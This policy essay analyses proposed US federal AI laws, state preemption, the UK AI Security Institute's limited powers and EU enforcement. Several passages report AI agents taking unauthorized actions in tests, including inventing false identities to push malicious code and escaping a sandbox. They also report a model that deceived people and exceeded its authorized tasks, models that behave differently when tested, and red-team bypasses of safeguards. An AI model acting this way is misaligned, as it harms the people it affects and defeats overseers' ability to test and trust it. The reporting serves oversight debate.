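In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It combined reporting duties like SB 53's with outside audits. It would have overridden any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" for three years. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) examines how courts would probably read that phrase.

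Suppose Congress passed the draft in March 2027 and California enacted AB 1 and SB 27 that September. The draft would immediately block SB 27's cap on computing power for research, because its definition of development includes training a model. It would probably also block AB 1's required risk assessments, because the definition covers evaluating a model before deployment.

California probably couldn't get around this by banning the release of a dangerous model instead of regulating its training, because the definition includes a developer's decision about whether a model is safe enough to deploy, which is the decision a release ban controls. Courts also tend to look at a state law's effects, not only its stated subject. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because it effectively regulated how slaughterhouses operated,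 which federal law did not let states do. Bullock expects the same reasoning to defeat any state law that developers could realistically obey only by changing how they develop models.

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the override when they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), states could not impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. The table applies both texts to several state measures. Its entries are interpretations of draft wording, and a court could disagree with any of them.

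| State measure | Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| State-assigned evaluators inside developers | Probably blocked for three years | Blocked |
| Reports of break-ins during testing | Probably blocked for three years | Blocked |
| Cap on computing power for AI research | Blocked for three years | May survive, but without the reports and evaluators that check it |
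| Ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model | Probably blocked for three years | Uncertain |
| Lawsuits under general law, such as California's against OpenAI | Allowed | Allowed |

The July wording names disclosure and auditing but not limits, so California might keep a cap on research yet lose the means to check whether companies obey it.

The three-year bar in the June draft would also be a drawback if time is short. In the earlier hypothetical example, a transparency law that delayed strict limits by two years took about 3.8 years to make up for the delay. With a three-year bar and the same odds, it would take about 5.7 years. The chance of a strict state law within five years would be 36% with the federal law and 41% without it. Congress could also extend the bar before it expired.

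Bullock still wanted Congress to pass a narrower version. The June draft would have let the Commerce Department license auditors and set minimum standards for the quality of frameworks. Bullock's example of a weak framework under SB 53 is xAI's, which describes the company's safeguards only in general terms. The draft also authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body. Bullock thinks only the federal government has the staff and legal powers for serious regulation, and that it needs to start building them up now. But Bullock judged the draft harmful on balance, because it would have blocked state laws from 2027 to 2029 that nobody could have passed in 2026.

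Bullock would have accepted an override of only those state laws that the federal law actually replaced. Seven weeks of feedback led to the July version of the bill, which he called "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" in a comment that Capitol Releases reproduced.

### From a moratorium to federal floors

Congress first considered overriding state AI laws without putting much in their place. A provision in the 2025 budget bill would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. The Trump administration kept trying, first with a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 it asked Congress for a light national framework that would override them, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal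 Framework* recounts.

SB 53 was an obvious text for a federal framework, but the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued that it would work much worse as a federal law than as a state law. California's legislature passes hundreds of substantial bills a year and can correct a bad definition, while Congress can take years to amend a law even when members agree that it needs changing. ARI therefore wanted any federal law to let an agency set safety standards, change which developers the law covers, and respond to emergencies. California's experience supports the point about speed, since legislators there proposed a fix for SB 53's incident definition within five months of the Hugging Face attack.

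Anthropic was among the developers that offered Congress their own proposals. Its 2025 transparency framework would have the largest developers disclose their safety practices. CSIS describes it as one of the lightest of the nine frameworks it compared. Anthropic also offered the framework to states, so it did not depend on preemption.

In its blueprint of June 2, 2026, OpenAI proposed a plan it called "reverse federalism," under which Congress would adopt the common parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws, add federal testing of the most capable models, and then stop states from regulating the same risks. The federal testers could recommend safeguards but could not block a release. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that Congress can override state laws in a day, while the tests and auditors meant to replace them would take years to develop. If the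 override came first, developers would temporarily face neither the state laws nor their replacements.

The July FRONTIER Act could have created such a gap. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would not require developers to publish frameworks or undergo audits until a year after enactment. Federal laws normally take effect on enactment, so unless Congress delayed the override, states could have lost their rules a year before the federal ones began.

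### Anthropic's draft bill

Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic proposed that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail safety tests. But the draft bill it later circulated in Congress, which *Politico* published on October 16, would have made this much harder. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court that a model posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that no other agency or official could have suspended a model.

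Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could close the policy window. It would have overridden SB 53 and similar laws, and stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It also would not have allowed the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or define a safe model at any point. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft required the court to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer and users, but not how leaving it available could cause harm.

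Hashim predicts that Congress would have lost interest in AI after passing the bill, but nobody can know that. Hashim's argument from the bill's text is more convincing because it doesn't depend on this prediction. The bill barred states from acting and didn't let the Commerce Department set standards, so stronger rules would have required another act of Congress.

Anthropic had a reason to want a judge involved. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using the company's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw it from the public. Bullock notes that the company got no due process. The FRONTIER Act addressed the lack of due process without requiring a court's permission in advance. The government could issue an order, and the developer could then demand a prompt hearing at which the government had to justify it.

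Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Cimino also suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms. Even Hashim said the draft had good provisions on company security and the risks of automated AI research.

### The accord and the December bills

On September 29, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord is voluntary, so it does not limit what they may release or override state law. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The audits could begin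 long before any that Congress requires, but companies could legally ignore the auditors' findings.

Two weeks before the signing, ARI (2026) and other groups had urged the Senate to pass standards that the government sets and enforces, and to leave states free to go further. The accord did not stop members of Congress from proposing both. By early December, they had three major bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

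Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of these proposals and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government standards. It would also let CAISI require companies to set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Jacobs calls the draft "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office.

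| Proposal | Does it set a limit? | Does it override the states? | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's transparency framework (2025) | No | No | A template with no date |
| OpenAI's blueprint (June 2026) | No | Yes, on the same frontier risks | Required testing starts once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Temporary emergency orders | Yes, on transparency, auditing and incident reports | Frameworks and audits one year after enactment |
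| White House accord (September 2026) | No | No | Auditors by December 31, 2026; control standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Anthropic's draft bill (October 2026) | Only by court order, for an imminent catastrophe | Yes, including state suspensions of models | Never introduced in the leaked form; under revision |
| Revised FRONTIER Act (late 2026) | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding standards | Not stronger state laws | After Commerce sets up a regulator |
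| MONITOR Act (December 2026) | Yes, approval before release | Not stronger state laws | After Commerce sets up a regulator |
| SAFE AI Act draft (late 2026) | Yes, government standards and possible limits on capability growth | Not stronger state laws | Emergency orders almost at once; most of the rest after 18 months |

If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in June 2027, most of it would take effect in December 2028. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem.

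Preemption could also return. Obernolte, who had long wanted to override state AI laws, is not formally a sponsor of the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan says the two are still talking. Any of these bills needs President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Republicans could ask for preemption in exchange for their support, as Obernolte did in June.

### Reviews and expiry dates

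Legislators who expect to need limits later can write that expectation into a transparency law. The mildest way is to require a review, as SB 53 does with its yearly recommendations, which the legislature is free to ignore.

A law can also limit a review to changes in one direction. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the July FRONTIER Act would have required the Commerce Department to revisit the computing threshold at least every two years, but only to consider raising it. The department could not have lowered the threshold to keep up with more efficient training.

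The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, has the most ambitious review clause. Developers could not deploy an advanced system until it met the bill's safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The Department of Energy would test the systems, and Congress would receive a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days. Under the bill's text on Congress.wiki, the plan must recommend standards and licensing requirements based on the test data.

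MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* praises the bill's deadline because it would push Congress to act. The deadline would at least make officials say what should follow from the test results they collect. But Congress could still decline to act on their plan. The bill has not become law, so nobody knows whether the deadline would work.

An expiry date is stronger because the law changes if legislators do nothing. The June draft's override would have lapsed after three years and returned power to the states. Such clauses have had mixed results. When the temporary bar in the 1965 cigarette law expired, Congress passed a binding limit but also a wider bar on state rules.

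ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes a condition instead of a date. States would keep full authority until Congress had enacted and implemented a strong federal framework. Congress could then override state laws only on the functions the framework covered. This would close the gap Khan describes, because state rules would still apply to developers if a federal agency fell behind.

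### Agency powers and automatic triggers

A transparency law can also let an agency set limits later without a new vote. The SAFE AI Act draft does this most clearly, but New York's amended RAISE Act probably does not.

Agencies have used such powers to set binding limits. California's Air Resources Board did this under AB 32, with a target set by the legislature. The Environmental Protection Agency had no such target when it set limits for power plants, and those limits did not last. Agencies can also be slow. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, the government still had not settled which incidents must be reported.

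Vague powers are also risky. The June draft let auditors judge whether a developer's safeguards were adequate but did not clearly specify what would happen if they were inadequate. Bullock thought CAISI might be able to fill this gap by regulation, but warned that courts have become sceptical of agencies that stretch their authority this way.

A trigger goes further by attaching a consequence to an event. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have had to hire licensed assessors. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have had to refer it within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who would then have decided whether to suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A first order would have lasted 45 days and a final one 90, so the government would have needed new findings each time it renewed the limit.

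Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer may release a model without penalty if CAISI misses its deadline for evaluating it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would instead make models wait until they met the criteria. If CAISI could evaluate 12 models a year and developers submitted 20, eight could be released under OpenAI's rule without a completed federal evaluation.

Congress has written a law before that would impose a limit if an agency missed a deadline. In 1984 it ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for hazardous waste, and banned companies from putting certain wastes in landfills if the agency had not set a standard for them by May 1990. The agency issued the last main group of standards that month. This is good evidence that a strict default can make an agency finish its work. However, engineers already knew how to treat much of that waste, and nobody has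 an equally settled way to make a frontier model safe.

If a law tightens its rules based on companies' own reports, companies have a reason to test less thoroughly or understate their results. A law that made strong safeguards compulsory once two developers reported dangerous biological capabilities would have this problem. A deadline avoids it. If the law instead banned releases above a stated capability level from January 2029 unless the state had set a safety standard, developers would want the state to finish the standard on time.

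## Testing bodies without power to stop a model

A law that bans releasing a model until it meets a standard needs people who can tell whether it does. Britain has employed such people since 2023, when it founded the first state institute for testing advanced AI. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute has over a hundred technical experts and tests leading developers' models, often before release, but it can't order a developer to do anything.

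Outside testing avoids one weakness of SB 53, which mostly lets developers choose their own tests and describe their own results. But Britain still has no binding law on frontier AI, though its governing party promised one in 2024. Critics of transparency laws can therefore ask whether a respected testing body took the law's place.

### The bill Britain did not pass

Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites press reports that the bill would make companies' existing voluntary safety commitments legally binding and move the UK's AI testing institute to arm's length from ministers. The campaign group ControlAI notes that the government also promised the testing institute a statutory basis.

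Like SB 53, this plan might not have stopped any release that a company's own commitments allowed. Even so, the government never introduced the bill. Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, as the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee confirmed in its November 18 report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, explained the government's position to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026. In the transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), Baroness Chakrabarti asked which regulators could block an AI system before anyone used it. Narayan could name only a 2025 data law that sets conditions for automated decisions. Chakrabarti then suggested that Britain had no system of prior approval for AI like the one for medicines. Narayan answered that AI was more like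 the internet than a medicine. He said existing regulators would check compliance after release and the institute would examine large models beforehand, a combination he called "an appropriate starting position".

This is good evidence for the substitution claim, because when asked about prior approval, a minister pointed to an institute that cannot approve or refuse anything. When another member asked about giving the institute a statutory basis, the minister said it already had unparalleled access to unreleased models and he had seen no reason to reform its design.

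But Narayan had other reasons. He preferred to identify particular harms and legislate for those, as the government had done when it sought powers over chatbots that fell outside its online safety law. Relations with Washington probably mattered as well. The Guardian's *UK delays plans to regulate AI as ministers seek to align with Trump administration* (2025) reported that they were the reason for the bill's delay. If so, the bill would have been delayed without an institute, and the institute mainly made the delay easier to defend. Cabinet papers from early 2025 could show whether ministers discussed the institute as an alternative to the bill.

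### Pressure for a law after the break-ins

Narayan told Parliament on July 8 that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). He also pointed out that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI already gave the institute early access to their main models. Two weeks later, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

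The institute soon reported a breakout in its own tests. Its staff recorded 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 test runs between July 25 and 28. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented false identities and tried and failed to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a real software project. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards to measure the most the models could do, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary use.

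Several parliamentarians concluded that voluntary testing was no longer enough. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether he still thought voluntary commitments were sufficient (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Members of the House of Lords called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems (Kelly, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, 2026). A week later, the human rights committee asked for a new AI law and an oversight body "with teeth" (Woollacott, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, 2026).

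On October 12 Narayan told developers that they should not release a system whose risks they could not adequately control, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). A release ban would require the same thing, but a company that ignored him would have broken no law. A few days earlier, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) had described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

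The government then tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents it as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen, with details to follow in secondary legislation. Smith (2026), in the critical opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it much more broadly, as letting ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run tests and penalize those that refuse. If Smith is right, the institute's access to models would no longer depend on goodwill. The bill had not passed by the end of November.

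On November 29 the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the growing risks of AI. It said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham had the letter published the next day and warned of a "dangerous tipping point" if AI systems began to build their successors without human control.

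The institute's experts helped to alarm the head of government, which does not fit the worry that evaluators keep officials calm. But he did not respond with a domestic law on frontier models. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he proposed an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. One of its four principles would be that independent experts can check how developers manage risk. In the meantime, he offered companies the institute's help with evaluations. The following day, Shehab Khan's *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (2026) reported that the government was still refusing to commit to new AI laws.

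People who want a law also cite the institute. ControlAI would make it the regulator. The Commons business committee praised its work but listed what voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee, including "action when public and company safety assessments differ". The institute therefore gave ministers a reason to wait, but it also gave their critics a body that Parliament could give powers to. By December 2026 only the ministers had got what they wanted, except perhaps on access to models.

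### Whether an outside test has ever stopped a model

Alfour claimed in *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI Corporations* that no outside evaluation had ever blocked, postponed or constrained a model. Several developers have held models back since then, but these cases weaken the claim only if an outside evaluator found the problem.

| Case | Who found the problem | What followed |
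|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in ChatGPT Agent (2025) | US government testers | OpenAI fixed them within a business day |
| Astra reaches a critical cyber threshold (August 2026) | OpenAI | Pause in some internal work |
| Agents escape a test environment again (September 2026) | OpenAI | Second pause in training |
| GPT-6.1 Astra falls short in alignment tests (September 2026) | OpenAI | Planned October release shelved |
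| Anthropic's next model (November 2026) | No single finding announced | Start of training delayed by at least six weeks |
| GPT-6.2 Astra defeats the institute's hardest cyber test (December 2026) | UK institute, supporting OpenAI's own rating | Model had come out in November |

The clearest case of a cancelled release came from OpenAI's own safety tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of its standards. The model reportedly deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI also caught the September escape itself, judging by the headline of Fortune's *OpenAI says its AI agents escaped a secure 'sandbox' again last weekend* (2026).

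The UK institute's most striking result came after OpenAI had decided to release the two models tested, too late to affect the launch. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network, without help, in every run they completed. The network had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute thought the result supported the "Critical" cyber rating that OpenAI had given both models. Outside confirmation is still useful, because it means the public need not take OpenAI's word.

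But Alfour's word "constrained" is too strong, because outside testers do get weaknesses fixed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes two flaws that CAISI, the US testing body, found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined these flaws with another technique to take over the session. British testers reported more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards, and some of these reports led to engineering fixes.

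Safeguards have also become harder to break while the institute has been testing them. Its December 2025 trends review found that the time staff needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*. Staff still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. Companies had their own reasons to improve, so the institute isn't responsible for all of the progress.

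CAISI, like its British counterpart, has no power to stop a release. The Commerce Department did force Fable 5 off the market in June, but it used export law. If an outside test prompted that order, Alfour's claim needs correcting, though the test would have mattered only because an official already had the legal power to act.

### METR's review of Anthropic

In October 2026, METR published an unusually critical outside assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

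METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples left out of the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell. Readers could not have learned this from Anthropic's report alone, so the review shows what evaluation can add to disclosure. The review also counts against Alfour's view that evaluators avoid criticizing developers in public.

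Six weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would delay training its next model until January to improve security and alignment. METR had criticized Anthropic on alignment, but crediting it with the delay would require internal messages or a statement from Anthropic. Amodei had already called for a slowdown in September, before METR's review came out, and he said no incident had prompted the delay. The delay may matter little, since the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

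Evaluators may have had more influence through the rules companies apply to themselves. METR worked on "responsible scaling policies", the forerunners of today's safety frameworks, and described them as a first step that concerned developers could take on their own. When OpenAI pauses work because a model crosses a threshold in its framework, it is using an idea that evaluators helped to develop. Alfour's test misses this influence because the company runs the decisive test itself. The company can also move the threshold.

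### European powers over models

Suppose the company in the earlier example gives the UK institute early access to its model, which can help make a biological weapon, three weeks before launch. The institute's staff find the weakness in the model's safeguards and tell the company and ministers. If the company launches anyway, no frontier AI law lets the institute or the AI minister stop it.

In the European Union, the company could also launch without prior approval, but the European Commission could then evaluate the model, restrict its access to the market and fine the company. The Commission has had these powers over general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). For a company with a turnover of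 €20 billion, that is €600 million. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

European legislators wrote these powers into the AI Act in 2024, when the British institute was only months old, so testing bodies did not produce them. The code of practice followed in July 2025, and the Commission could enforce the rules a year later. The code spells out what the Act's general duties on risk mean in practice, and companies can follow it to show that they comply. It gives officials something definite to check, and evaluators' methods help them check it. As with California's AB 32, the legislature committed itself first and left much of the technical detail for later.

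It is still uncertain whether the powers are usable. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models. It planned to open formal investigations of both as early as December, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters summarized on December 4. No fine or market restriction on a general-purpose model appears to have followed so far. The first cases are also awkward because the break-ins happened during testing, and some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers them.

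These powers may reduce or delay access to models. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 11% of model releases in the EU compared with the United States. The figure was 7% in Britain, which has no frontier AI law. If the two markets are otherwise similar, the AI Act can explain only about four of the 11 percentage points. These delays in reaching one market also don't show that a dangerous model was held back because of a test.

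### What a test adds when nobody has to act

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a three-part definition of accountability: outsiders can see what an organization does, a competent body can make it justify itself, and that body can impose consequences. Rost rates the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of medical devices as strong on accountability because it has all three, including the power to withdraw a device. An evaluator such as the UK institute provides much of the visibility, and parliamentary committees can get some justification by questioning executives, but nobody in Britain can impose consequences.

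In his October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan compared the institute to Britain's first factory inspectors. He said Parliament's laws to protect children in mills achieved little until the government appointed four inspectors in 1833. He concluded that a state needs expert institutions as well as laws. That is a fair reading of the history, but the 1833 inspectors had limits on children's working hours to enforce, and Britain's AI inspectors have no equivalent limits.

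If a developer faces no consequences for ignoring a test result, its response depends on how much time and revenue it would lose by fixing the problem. It will usually fix a flaw that takes a day to repair, because it doesn't want attackers to find it. But if the only remedy is to retrain the model and lose three months of sales, the developer has to weigh that loss against a warning it can legally ignore. Evaluators therefore have the least influence in the cases where a release ban would matter most.

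A good result also proves less than a bad one. Rost notes that recent models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour, so a model that passes may still be dangerous. If a model helps a tester plan an attack, the test has established that it can do so. Officials who can stop a release could act on a bad result. Where nobody has that power, a bad result may change nothing, while a good one can still reassure ministers. Publishing bad results promptly, as the institute did in July with its own agents' misconduct, reduces this danger.

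The Commons business committee treats access to models and the power to stop them as separate gaps in British law. It still listed both a month after the government tabled its cyber amendment. Closing the first gap would let the institute test a model without the developer's consent, but keeping that model off the market would require a further power.
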